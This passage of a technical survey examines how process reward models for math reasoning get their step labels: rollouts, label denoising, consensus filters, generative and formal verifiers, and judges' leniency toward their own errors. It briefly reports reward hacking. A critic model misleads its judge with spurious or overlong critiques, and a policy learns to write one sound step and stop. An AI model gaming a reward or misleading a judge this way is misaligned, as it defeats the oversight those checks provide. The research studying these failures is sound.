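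The judge was also a bottleneck. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the critic alone, using the answer key. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. In the formula, a high f helps little if j is low.

A critic can also win by raising s, the chance that the judge accepts a false objection. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will normally learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

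They contrast their result with a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, where the generator became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious critiques. One difference they point to is that the starting model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems. They think this is why the researchers weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

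The generator's accuracy can rise while the verdicts get worse, because training compares each solution with others to the same problem. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that correct solutions win only 10% of the time and wrong ones 5%. The correct solutions still score above average, so the generator learns to write them. But anyone who used the verdicts as labels would mark 90% of the correct solutions wrong.

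## Removing the policy's competence from rollout labels

Suppose a completer succeeds in 20% of its rollouts from some step. The step may be valid, with a completion rate of 0.20, or invalid, with a recovery rate of 0.20. More rollouts would estimate the success rate more precisely but wouldn't distinguish between these cases, because the rate depends on both the step's validity and the completer's ability.

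The advantage, which compares neighbouring steps, has the same ambiguity. Any method that uses rollouts to determine whether a step is valid must therefore add either a second measurement or an assumption about the policy that completes them.

Li and colleagues add only an assumption about label noise, that each label has the same probability of being flipped. They argue that label-1 steps with very low success rates behave like flipped labels, so they favor solutions that contain both labels and whose label-1 steps have high success rates. A PRM trained on the top 10% of solutions by this rule matched one trained on the full dataset and did about 4% better than one trained on a random 10%. This saves a lot of training, but the rule also selects against valid steps on hard problems, because their success rates are low too.

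### Dividing by the success rate on the problem

The SCAN method of Ding and colleagues compares a step's success rate with the same completer's success rate on the whole problem. For a step with success rate V on a problem that the completer solves at rate S, the corrected label is:

corrected label = min(V / S, 1)

If the completer solves a problem 20% of the time, a valid step with a success rate of 0.20 gets a label of 1 instead of 0.20. The correction also makes labels from weak and strong completers more comparable, which helps when a dataset mixes them.

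The full rule applies this correction only near the supposed error. The completer runs eight rollouts from each step in turn and stops at the first step from which none succeeds. That step gets the label 0, the two steps before it get the corrected label, and all earlier steps get 1. The rule reflects the finding that rollouts often locate an error slightly too late. Suppose a completer solves a problem 80% of the time, and step 7 of a solution is the first from which no rollout succeeds. If its success rates at steps 5 and 6 are 0.50 and 0.25, those steps get labels of 0.63 and 0.31. Steps 1 to 4 get 1, and step 8 gets no label.

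The division assumes that a completer finishes from a valid step about as often as it solves the problem from scratch. Even when this is true, invalid steps can get high labels. An invalid step with a success rate of 0.15 on the problem solved 20% of the time gets 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. In the rough formula used earlier, a completer that detects an error with probability d and then finishes with probability c has a recovery rate of d × c. If S is about equal to c, the corrected label for an invalid step is about d. The label then no longer depends on how well the completer finishes, but it still depends on how often the completer detects errors, so a completer that nearly always detects them would give almost every step a label near 1.

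A valid step can still get a low label if it starts a route that is harder than average for the completer. The cap also gives the true step and the false rule the same label of 1 in the train ticket problem, where the completer's success rate was 0.50 from the problem alone, 0.75 after the true step and 0.95 after the false rule.

Ding and colleagues sample 64 or 128 solutions to each MATH training problem and use only problems that the model solves often. They run the labelling procedure on solutions with a wrong answer, and label every step correct if the answer is right. This saves about 80 rollouts for a ten-step solution with a right answer, but any false step in it gets a positive label. They acknowledge that their method can't detect these errors.

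On ProcessBench, denoising cut the share of solutions with a wrongly placed error from 56.2% to 19.1% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama completer, and from 51.8% to 29.4% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen one. Most of this reduction probably came from dropping problems that the completer rarely solves, because dividing a success rate by S can't change which step is the first with no successes.

The paper's headline result is a rise in ProcessBench F1 from 19.9 to 59.1, but 19.9 is the starting model's score when prompted to judge steps, before any training as a PRM. The same model scores 28.9 when trained on the Math-Shepherd data, which is a fairer baseline, though that dataset also differs in its problems and solutions. Training on PRM800K's human labels gives 56.5.

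On average, the PRM trained with the whole SCAN method did slightly better than the one trained on human labels, but only because of the easier problems. Its F1 on GSM8K was 80.9, against 68.2 for the human-label PRM. On OlympiadBench its F1 was 45.9, against 50.7, and it accepted only 47.8% of correct solutions, against 87.3%, so false negatives on hard problems were evidently still common. In a small check of 60 errors, the SCAN PRM caught 15 of 20 calculation errors, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones.

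### Discarding rollouts that correct the step

Xie and colleagues use the filter described earlier rather than adjusting the success rate. They have a language model look for successful rollouts that explicitly revised the step, and they count these as failures.

This deals with explicit corrections, but a completer can also recover without stating one. In the train ticket problem, it can follow the false rule and reach £40, so the rollout contains no revision to detect.

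Even a small share of silent recoveries can make the filter much less effective, because a hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds. Suppose a completer recovers from an error in half of its rollouts, and one recovery in five is silent. Even if the filter removes every open correction, each rollout still succeeds with probability 0.10, so eight rollouts give the invalid step a label of 1 with probability 0.57. That is much lower than the 0.996 without a filter, but most such errors would still pass.

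The filter that Xie and colleagues actually used may do better than this, because their prompt is stricter than their definition. They instruct the language model to decide whether the step is correct, and to accept it only if it is mathematically valid and the rollout builds on it without repairing it. A capable model could therefore reject a rollout in which the policy silently ignores an error. But then some of the improvement comes from the model's judgement of the step, and we can't tell from the experiment how much comes from detecting revisions.

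A 7-billion-parameter judge raised the F1 of the general 7-billion-parameter completer's labels by 16 points. By the calculation behind the earlier table of seven completers, the labels caught more invalid steps, up from 21% to 35% of all steps, but passed fewer valid ones, down from 40% to 34%. The judge must therefore have wrongly rejected successful rollouts from some valid steps. The best filtered labels in the experiment caught invalid steps amounting to 45% of all steps, so this completer's filtered labels still passed invalid steps amounting to at least 10%.

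### Letting the reward model correct its labels

Turning successes into failures can't repair a false negative. To repair those, Xie and colleagues let the PRM revise its own training labels:

1. Train a PRM on the filtered labels.
2. Use it to score every step in the training data.
3. Where the score differs from the label by more than a threshold, replace the label with the score.
4. Train again on the revised labels, and repeat.

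They did this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The filter alone had raised ProcessBench F1 from 30.4 to 44.3, and these revisions raised it to 57.4.

The method assumes that a large disagreement is more likely to come from a wrong label than from a PRM error. This is reasonable if most similar steps are labeled correctly, because the PRM learns the majority pattern. It fails if most labels for some kind of step are wrong. Suppose completers usually recover from a certain kind of error, so that 80% of these invalid steps have the label 1. A PRM that cannot tell these steps apart would score them all at about 0.8. The wrong labels differ from this score by only 0.2, so the first round keeps them, but the correct labels of 0 differ by 0.8, so it replaces them with 0.8.

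The rise in F1 suggests that the PRM's revisions did more good than harm. One reason may be that the PRM started from a model that was already good at mathematics. Where the labels were inconsistent, this ability could help it identify the better ones, in effect serving as the second measurement.

The final PRM became much better at finding errors, but there is little sign that it stopped rejecting difficult valid steps. On OlympiadBench, the share of errors it located rose from 22.5% to 35.8%, but the share of correct solutions it accepted slipped from 61.2% to 60.5%. Acceptance rose by about six points on Omni-MATH and barely changed on the two easier subsets. If the main effect had been to remove false negatives, the PRM should have accepted many more correct solutions.

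### Keeping labels that a judge confirms

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team use a *consensus filter*. A language model judge identifies the first error in each solution, and they keep the solution only if the rollouts place the first error at the same step. About 40% of their 860,000 samples passed. A PRM trained on those samples had a ProcessBench F1 of 46.3, compared with 40.1 for training on all the samples with rollout labels and 46.5 for training on all the samples with the judge's labels. The filtered PRM needed fewer training samples but was no better than the one trained on the judge's labels alone.

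In a larger run, about half of three million samples passed, and the results were far better.

| Labels in the larger run | F1 before filtering | F1 after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40.2 | 66.5 |
| Soft | 40.2 | 49.3 |

Extra data made almost no difference before filtering, but afterwards the larger dataset did much better than the smaller one (66.5 against 46.3). One would expect this if the filter removed bias. The comparison isn't exact, because the two runs may have differed in other ways.

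Hard and soft labels differ because soft labels bring back the influence of the completer's ability, which the judge has helped to remove. Once the judge has confirmed where the first error is, the earlier steps are probably valid. A hard label gives them all a 1, but a soft label might give one of them 0.25 because the completer often fails later. Zhang and colleagues similarly object that soft labels below 1 for completely correct steps make it harder to tell right from wrong.

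The filter leaves too few recoverable errors and too few correct solutions to hard problems in the data. If the completer recovers from an error 25% of the time, there is only a 10% chance that all eight rollouts fail, so the filter usually drops solutions with such errors. The filter keeps a correct solution only if at least one rollout succeeds from every step. If ten steps each have a completion rate of 0.20, this happens only about 16% of the time, even with a perfect judge.

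Correcting rollout labels still helps when a judge checks them. Ding and colleagues combined their method with a consensus filter that used QwQ-32B as the judge. With 100,000 samples, F1 was 60.8 with their corrections and 52.5 without them.

Agreement is good evidence only if the judge and the completer tend to make different mistakes. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) states this requirement formally for biology questions, such as whether switching off one gene affects the activity of another. The method collects step labels from several rollout models and from a language model prompted in three ways, then takes a majority vote. It measures how much these sources agree about each step and about the 20 most similar steps in the dataset. The theory assumes that a reliability score based on this agreement equals the probability that the majority label is correct.

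That assumption would fail if the sources made the same mistakes. All of them use the known final answer, so they might all approve an invented biological mechanism that happens to lead to it. Questions with two possible answers also make rollouts weak evidence. A completer that guesses is right half the time, so eight guesses would give a hard label of 1 with probability 99.6%. Chan and colleagues reduce this risk by using a 50% success rate as the cut-off between the two labels.

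### Comparing weak and strong completers

Running rollouts with a second completer also gives a second measurement. *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which the problem asks for the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The solution so far has wrongly factored 133 as 13 × 10. A weak completer continues with these numbers and gets a fraction. A strong one uses the fact that the squares must come from whole numbers, finds 7 × 19 and reaches the right answer, 205. The step gets a hard label of 0 from the weak completer and 1 from the strong one.

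Wang and colleagues keep only the steps that get the same hard label from both completers. A step is probably valid if even the weak completer can finish from it, and probably invalid if even the strong one cannot. When only the strong one succeeds, the step may be valid but difficult, or wrong but repairable. Rollouts can't distinguish these cases, so the filter drops such steps.

They tested the idea on 50 problems from PRM800K, with eight rollouts per step. Individually, the weak completers' labels were 78.2% and 80.1% accurate, and the strong completers' were 83.4% and 84.7% accurate. For each pair of completers, the table compares the accuracy of the labels they agreed on with the accuracy expected if the two made mistakes independently.

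| Pair of completers | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B (both weak) | 93.5% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B (both strong) | 96.5% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B | 94.7% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-72B | 95.3% | 95.2% |

Two completers of similar strength evidently make many of the same mistakes, even when they come from different developers. Weak completers fail from the same valid steps, and strong completers repair the same errors. Pairing a weak completer with a strong one works almost as well as using two independent sources would. The exact figures are uncertain with only 50 problems, but the differences between the pairs are large.

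Agreed labels can be accurate overall and still fail badly on invalid steps. Suppose the weak completer has a completion rate of 0.30 and a recovery rate of 0.05, while the strong one has 0.90 and 0.40. With eight rollouts each, both give the label 1 to 94% of valid steps. They also both give the label 1 to 33% of invalid steps, and both give the label 0 to only 1%, because the strong completer nearly always recovers at least once. If 80% of the steps are valid, the agreed labels are 92% accurate, but almost every invalid step that the filter keeps has the wrong label.

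This extreme did not occur in Wang and colleagues' dataset, where 21% of the labels are negative. It is more likely when completers check and revise their own work. The researchers also added more completers, but this did not significantly improve accuracy.

The cleaner labels improved best-of-8 selection only slightly. On MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, PRMs trained on 5,000 filtered samples chose right answers 74.1% of the time, compared with 73.1% for PRMs trained on 5,000 random samples. With further improvements to training, the filtered samples gave 75.2%, close to the 75.5% from 300,000 ordinary samples. The main benefit was therefore saving compute, since the small dataset took about a 45th of the GPU time to produce. Best-of-8 scores only the final answer, so it may understate how much the filter helped PRMs find errors in the reasoning.

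### Measuring belief in the answer

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* does without most rollouts. A language model assigns a probability to any given text, so researchers can measure how strongly it expects the right answer before and after it reads a step. The method also measures how strongly it expects several wrong answers:

label score = log [P(right answer, with step) / P(right answer, without step)] − average of log [P(wrong answer, with step) / P(wrong answer, without step)]

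The average covers four wrong answers, usually sampled from the labelling model, and four wordings of the prompt. The method then rescales the result to a soft label between 0 and 1. Labelling took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens than with eight rollouts per step.

The first logarithm resembles SCAN's ratio of success rates, but it uses the probability the model immediately assigns to the answer instead of rollouts. A PRM trained on this term alone ranked an incorrect step above a correct one more than half the time. When the wrong answers were included, the PRM ranked the correct step higher 76.5% of the time, compared with 75.9% for a PRM trained on rollout labels. Evidently, a step can make the right answer seem more likely without being sound, and comparing the right answer with wrong ones removes much of this effect.

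ProcessBench F1 rose from 27.7 with rollout labels to 34.6, and to 36.8 in a version that used rollouts for the first step, where the model's beliefs are least reliable. The gain came from locating more errors, but the PRM accepted fewer correct solutions on Omni-MATH, 42.3% compared with 53.9% with rollout labels.

Belief still depends on the labelling model's ability. Switching to polar coordinates makes the integral of the bell curve easy, but this valid and useful step may barely change the probabilities a weak model assigns. The train ticket problem also remains unsolved. Suppose the model initially assigns probabilities of 0.50 to £40 and 0.25 to £42. The true first step changes these to 0.75 and 0.20, while the false rule changes them to 0.95 and 0.01. The true step scores 0.6 and the false rule scores 3.9.

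### An experiment that would separate the two

These methods all try to correct labels without first measuring how much validity and ability each contribute. An experiment could measure this directly by changing three things independently:

- **The step.** Each valid step has a minimally corrupted twin in the same place, such as "After the rise the ticket costs £55" instead of "£50". Human checkers confirm that the twin is false and leads to a wrong answer if the rest of the solution follows it correctly.
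- **The completer.** Several models from one family, from weak to very strong, continue from every prefix.
- **Permission to revise.** In half of the rollouts the completer may correct earlier steps. In the other half it must accept them and continue.

The quantity to compare is the gap in success rate between a valid step and its twin. The two share a problem and a position, so the problem's difficulty affects both.

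If success rates measure validity, the gap should be large whether or not the completer may revise. It may be smaller for weak completers, which often fail anyway, but it should grow as they improve. If success rates mainly measure whether the completer can finish, the gap should depend heavily on permission. With the rough formula and the invented rates used earlier, it would be c × (1 − d) when revision is allowed and c when it is not:

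| Completer | Completion rate (c) | Detection rate (d) | Gap, revision allowed | Gap, revision forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Very strong | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.98 |

The two hypotheses differ most for a very strong completer that may revise, where one predicts the largest gap in that column and the other predicts almost none.

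Existing studies cover parts of this design, and all of them let the model revise earlier steps. Von Recum and colleagues inserted one wrong step into models' reasoning on logic problems and measured how often the models recovered. Given those recovery rates, the gap between success rates after valid and wrong steps is at most 0.2 percentage points for QwQ-32B and 37 points for their 1.5-billion-parameter model. This favours the view that success rates measure the ability to finish, at least on problems the models can already solve. But the inserted steps weren't minimal changes to valid ones, and some may have been true.

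Ding and colleagues ran four completers on naturally occurring errors, and Xie and colleagues ran seven on human-labelled steps. In both studies the valid and invalid steps came from different places and often from different problems, so difficulty could explain some of the gap. The filter for openly corrected rollouts comes closest to forbidding revision, but it is applied only after the rollouts are finished. If a completer that openly corrected an error had not been allowed to do so, it might have failed or recovered silently.

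None of these studies forbade revision, so that half of the design is untested. Testing it would take care, because a completer may ignore an instruction not to revise. If a rollout succeeded from a corrupted step, the completer would have either revised the step despite the instruction or recovered without stating the correction, and researchers would have to read the rollout to tell which. They would also need to check that the instruction doesn't lower success from valid steps.

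The experiment would take fairly little compute. With 200 pairs of steps, three completers and 32 rollouts for each combination, it would need 76,800 rollouts, about 1% of the number needed to label a million steps with eight rollouts each. If the gap returned when revision was forbidden, developers could also label steps using strong completers that aren't allowed to revise. This method would still give the label 0 to valid steps from which even the strongest completer can't finish.

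## Checking a step without finishing the solution

A model can check whether a step follows from the problem and the earlier steps without finishing the solution, so it can accept a valid step even if no completer could finish from there. For example, to accept the squaring trick for the bell curve integral, it must work out why the squared integral equals a double integral, but it doesn't have to evaluate the double integral.

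The score now depends on the judge's competence. A stronger judge should pass more valid steps and fewer invalid ones, whereas a stronger completer passes more of both. For example, a judge can use one counterexample to reject the false rule about percentages in the train ticket problem.

### Verifiers that reason before they score

The simplest judge is an existing model prompted to check each step. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, tried this with open reasoning models and found several problems. Changing a few words of the prompt could move the F1 score by 3 to 4 points. Some checks looped and never reached a verdict. In others, the model ignored the written solution and solved the problem from scratch. The check then depends on the final answer again, and a judge that only compares answers would approve the false rule because it leads to £40.

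A small amount of training fixed most of this. A 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote checks of solutions from PRM800K, with a verdict on every step. The researchers kept 1,000 checks whose verdicts all matched the human labels, about 8,000 in total, and trained other models to write similar checks. The resulting model, ThinkPRM, takes a problem and a partial solution and returns a written analysis with a verdict on each step. It beat ordinary PRMs trained on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K by up to 8 F1 points on ProcessBench. Training on so few labels can't have taught the model much mathematics, so its score depends mainly on what the base model could already do.

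The verifier's performance depended heavily on which checks were kept for training. In one comparison, Khalifa and colleagues kept a check if its verdict on the last step matched the correctness of the final answer, regardless of its verdicts on earlier steps. This gave them 128,000 checks instead of 65,000, but the verifier trained on them was substantially worse at guiding beam search.

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier that analyses a step in words, writes and runs a short program to test it, and then gives a verdict. The initial training labels came from rollouts, with a step counted as correct if the success rate after it was at least 0.8 times the rate before it. On its own, this threshold would reject a valid step that lowers the policy's success rate from 50% to 10%, and accept the false rule about percentages, which raises it from 50% to 95%. But the researchers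 then applied a consensus filter with QwQ-32B as the judge, which would have removed both of these cases if the judge was good. About half of the solutions survived the filter.

The 7-billion-parameter GenPRM scored 75.2 on ProcessBench. A model trained on the same data to give a verdict immediately, without analysis or code, scored 60.0. Changing the rule for turning rollouts into labels made much less difference, with ordinary hard labels giving 73.2. Averaging eight judgements of each step raised GenPRM's score to 80.5. With the same averaging, a version trained and run with only written analysis scored 78.8, and one with only code scored 69.6, so most of the gain came from the analysis.

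Progress since then has been modest for verifiers of this size, since the 14-billion-parameter GPRM scored only 75.8 in 2026.

### Errors the judge would make itself

Averaging several judgements removes random mistakes but not mistakes that the judge makes every time, just as extra rollouts can't remove the bias in a hard label. This matters for methods such as *ScalePRM* (2025), which trains PRMs using more verification compute instead of ground truth.

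A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently made the same error. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made that error on only 9.6% of them.

Judges are also more lenient towards their own errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged the same wrong answers to medical questions about images, without being told which of the six had written each one. The analysis allowed for some judges being more lenient in general and some models' errors being harder to spot. Every model was still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written the answer itself, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At these ratios, a model that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 50% and 79% of its own.

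*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a similar bias within model families. Judges accepted more wrong solutions when the solutions they were checking were more like their own. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own work and most from having it checked by a model of another family. This weakens the agreement test behind GenPRM, because the model that wrote the solutions, the completer and the judge were all Qwen models.

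These three studies concern whole answers, and the evidence for individual steps is less clear. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own olympiad solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, and they connect this with earlier evidence that models struggle to correct themselves. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to find.

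In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both people and models found a missing premise harder to spot than a contradiction or an invented fact, possibly because a knowledgeable reader fills the gap without noticing it, much as a completer silently repairs a step. If so, this is an exception to the rule that a stronger judge makes fewer errors of both kinds.

### Showing the judge only the premises

A judge that reads a long solution has to find the few earlier statements that the current step uses. Its previous verdicts may also affect its later ones. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that once ThinkPRM had marked one step wrong, it became more likely to mark later steps wrong.

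Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, tried to solve this by showing the judge less. Their method works as follows:

1. A model lists the premises of each step, meaning the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it.
2. The model checks the step by itself for mathematical errors.
3. It checks whether the step is consistent with its premises, without seeing the rest of the solution.
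4. A program follows the links between steps and marks an otherwise sound step as an *accumulation error* if one of its premises is wrong.

In the train ticket problem, the step that takes 20% of the original £40 misreads the question. The next step, £50 − £8 = £42, is correct arithmetic, but the £8 comes from the earlier mistake, so the step would be an accumulation error. This category makes clear how to label steps after the first error.

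The table gives the average accuracy of the labels in percent. The solutions came from a small Llama model and are grouped by whether the final answer was right.

| Judge and problems | Wrong answer, all earlier steps shown | Wrong answer, premises only | Right answer, all earlier steps shown | Right answer, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, GSM8K | 58.4 | 74.5 | 98.6 | 94.7 |
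| Llama 3.1 70B, MATH | 55.6 | 70.9 | 96.2 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 53.8 | 65.2 | 98.3 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o, MATH | 50.9 | 70.1 | 98.6 | 91.8 |

Much of the improvement on wrong-answer solutions came from accumulation errors. On GSM8K, the Llama judge's accuracy rose from 12% to 58% on accumulation errors and from 61% to 75% on steps with an error of their own. The two methods also differ in more than the context given to the judge. With full context, the judge chose among all the labels at once, whereas in the new method it answers separate questions and a program identifies accumulation errors.

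To find the first error, a judge must accept every correct step before it. The Llama judge's accuracy on correct steps in these solutions fell from 97% to 89%. If its mistakes are independent, its chance of finding an error that follows five correct steps falls from about 52% to 41%. With only one correct step before the error, the chance rises from 59% to 67%. GPT-4o lost less accuracy on correct steps, so its chance would rise slightly even with five correct steps before the error.

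Missed premises explain only a small part of the loss. When Mukherjee and colleagues gave the Llama judge the reference premises instead of its own, its accuracy on correct steps was still only 90%. The reference labels came from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with the error labels in five.

The method therefore needs a model that can find the premises and then judge the step. The larger models found over 90% of the premises. The smallest Llama judge, with 8 billion parameters, became less accurate overall on MATH when given only the premises it had chosen.

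### Steps that a program can check

Lean is a programming language in which people and models write proofs that a small, trusted program can check. If Lean accepts a step, the step follows from what came before, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's mathematical competence.

Valid steps can still differ in how likely a prover is to finish from them. Suppose the task is to prove that a² + b² ≥ 2ab for all real numbers a and b. One possible step reduces this to (a − b)² ≥ 0, which is easy to prove. Another uses the fact that b² is never negative to reduce it to a² ≥ 2ab. Lean would accept both reductions because both implications are valid. But the second goal is false when a and b are both 1, so no prover can finish from it without going back.

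AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, uses Lean to check whether a step is valid and, separately, a neural network to estimate how promising the remaining goals are. A good estimate would be high after the first reduction and very low after the second. It can also be low for a sound step that leads to a lemma beyond the system's current ability. A bad estimate wastes search time, but it can't make Lean accept an invalid proof.

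Formal checkers can also supply training labels for PRMs that score steps written in ordinary language. For logic problems, *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) turns each step into a separate logical claim and checks it with Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. For grade-school mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model first translates the problems into statements for Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. Nobody has to read the steps or run rollouts, and the labels don't depend on whether a model can finish the solution.

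A PRM trained this way still only predicts validity, however, and it has to work on problems unlike those in its training data. In the mathematical setup of *VeriBound* (2026), the training tasks have formal labels, but the test tasks, such as general-knowledge questions, may have no formal check. Their true labels may have to come from people or stronger models.

### When the formal statement is wrong

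A proof checker guarantees only the statement it is given. Suppose a model translates the train ticket problem as 40 × 1.25 − 0.20 × 40. Lean will confirm that this equals 42. The proof is valid, but it is for a different problem, in which the price falls by 20% of its original value.

A person or program must therefore judge the translation. *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) uses compiler feedback to train a verifier for translations into Lean, labeling steps by where the first error occurs. This catches translations that Lean can't process, but the mistranslated ticket problem would compile without errors.

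*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) checks individual steps in translations into the language of Z3. A step is automatically labelled bad if Z3 can't parse the translation so far, or if the conditions already contradict each other when the problem is known to have a solution. Otherwise a language model judges the step, and a second model settles disagreements between the first model and Z3. The method also creates examples without any model judgement by corrupting one condition in a correct translation and using Z3 to confirm that the meaning has changed. The labels for these corrupted examples are exact, but producing them requires a correct translation.

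A developer could instead translate an informal solution into Lean one step at a time, with each step's premises as assumptions, and run an automatic prover on each one. A proof would establish the formal claim. If the prover fails, the step may be false, the translation may have left out a premise, or the prover may be too weak. The result still depends on the prover's ability, although it only has to prove one step rather than complete the rest of the solution. Trying to prove each step's negation as well would identify some of the false steps and leave the rest undecided.

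Mukherjee and colleagues chose not to use Lean because translating reasoning into it is difficult and often requires already knowing the solution. Outside mathematics and programming, most reasoning has no formal version. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes a weaker check for reasoning that a developer can build from program-like operations, each of which specifies the kind of input and output it allows. A program can enforce these rules exactly, without a learned verifier that a policy might exploit. But a rule that only requires a price to be a positive number accepts both £40 and £42, even if only one is correct.

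### Training without step labels

Two methods from 2026 train a PRM without human, rollout or formal labels for individual steps. One uses a language model's own judgment of what is correct, and the other uses final answers.

Gadetsky and colleagues start with a general 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They place a plus or minus sign after each step and take the probability the model gives to that sign. If the probabilities of a plus after three steps are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the score for a first error at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. The other scores are 0.22 for no error, 0.18 for a first error at step 2 and 0.10 for a first error at step 1.

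The method scores about 13 solutions in one sequence, so the signs on earlier solutions act as examples for later ones. This improves the judgements, but the model can also assign high probability to the same verdict for every solution. The method therefore adds a penalty when more than about three-quarters of the solutions in a batch have their first error at step 1 or no error at all. It then trains a PRM from the same model to choose the error positions with the best joint score.

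Training uses no reference answers, so the PRM learns to judge validity as the base model understands it. The trained PRM finds errors considerably better than the base model does when judging one solution at a time. But if the base model consistently accepts a false theorem, training cannot correct that error. The PRM also rejects many correct solutions to hard problems, accepting only 55% of correct solutions on OlympiadBench and 48% on Omni-MATH.

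Jia and colleagues train on whether the final answer is right. Their PRM gives each prefix a probability p of containing an error, and a weighted average of these probabilities must predict whether the whole solution fails:

predicted failure = Σ w × p, where w is proportional to e^(p/α)

Prefixes with a high error probability get more weight, and a small α makes the highest probability dominate. For probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the prediction is 0.54 when α is 1 and 0.87 when α is 0.2. Using only the highest probability fails in practice, because the PRM learns to examine the final answer and its predictions for earlier prefixes are not useful.

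The table compares ProcessBench F1 scores. The unsupervised PRM uses a larger, general-purpose base model, while the other three use 7-billion-parameter mathematics models.

| Source of supervision | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rollout labels, retrained by Jia and colleagues | 59.2 | 31.1 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 27.8 |
| Final answers, Jia and colleagues | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
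| Base model's own judgement, Gadetsky and colleagues | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
| Human step labels, PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Jia and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a small enough α, their training finds the true label of every prefix. The proof assumes that a solution fails exactly when some prefix contains an error. They acknowledge that this isn't strictly true when solutions are judged by their final answers, since flawed reasoning can reach the right answer.

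When the labels are final answers, the theorem's assumption holds exactly if we call a prefix "bad" when the policy that wrote the solutions can never reach the right answer from it. A solution with a right answer then has no bad prefix, and one with a wrong answer has at least one, the complete solution. So the ideal PRM would learn this label, which is the hard label with unlimited rollouts.

The theorem still depends on the completion rate, because another of its assumptions limits how much more often a sound prefix may appear in failed solutions than in successful ones. For a prefix with completion rate c, that ratio is (1 − c)/c. It is 9 when c is 0.10 and 99 when c is 0.01, and it grows without bound as c approaches zero. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weakest for valid steps from which the policy can rarely finish.

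The PRM does much better than this ideal suggests, probably because visible mistakes are good evidence that a solution will fail. The technique for locating errors also works well when the labels are about whether the reasoning is valid. In a separate test, the researchers used PRM800K's human labels to mark only whether each solution contained an error anywhere. With α set to 0.2, a PRM trained on these labels located errors almost as well as one trained on every step label. A developer who can get reliable judgements of whole solutions may therefore not need labels for each step.

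A policy rewarded for valid steps can also learn to stop before it solves the problem. When Gadetsky and colleagues trained policies with their PRM, the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose 4 points more than it did with a reward for right answers. But a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model eventually learned to write a single sensible step and stop. Asked to solve an equation with an absolute value, for example, it correctly described the two possible cases and solved neither. With a PRM trained on human labels, the same model collapsed sooner and wrote empty or nonsensical answers.

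### One score for soundness and another for success

A separate score for future success could discourage a policy from stopping after one sound step. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, built a model called BiRM that gives both scores. They took the idea from A*, a classic method for finding the shortest path, which adds the distance already travelled to an estimate of the distance left. BiRM has one output for the correctness of the steps so far and another for the chance of reaching the right answer:

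score = correctness + β × value

The value labels come from eight rollouts per step, as in *Math-Shepherd*. The correctness labels come from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which was given the solution and the reference answer. Its prompt said to mark a step "correct" only if it rests on accurate premises and helps solve the problem, and to mark a valid step that doesn't help "unnecessary". The correctness score therefore measures usefulness as well as validity, and it is affected by DeepSeek-V3's labeling mistakes. The value score still depends on the model that completes the rollouts.

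On PRMBench, a model trained only on correctness was better at finding errors near the start of a solution than one trained only on value, which was better near the end. This fits the expectation that rollout labels are least accurate for early steps. BiRM did better than both throughout the solution.

BiRM also chose better answers from the 512 solutions that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model generated for each MATH-500 problem. It picked a correct one 63.4% of the time, compared with 58.4% for the correctness-only PRM and 60.4% for a PRM trained on rollout labels. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because Chen and colleagues used a different β for each model and benchmark, from 1.0 to 3.5, and the single-score models had no such setting to adjust.

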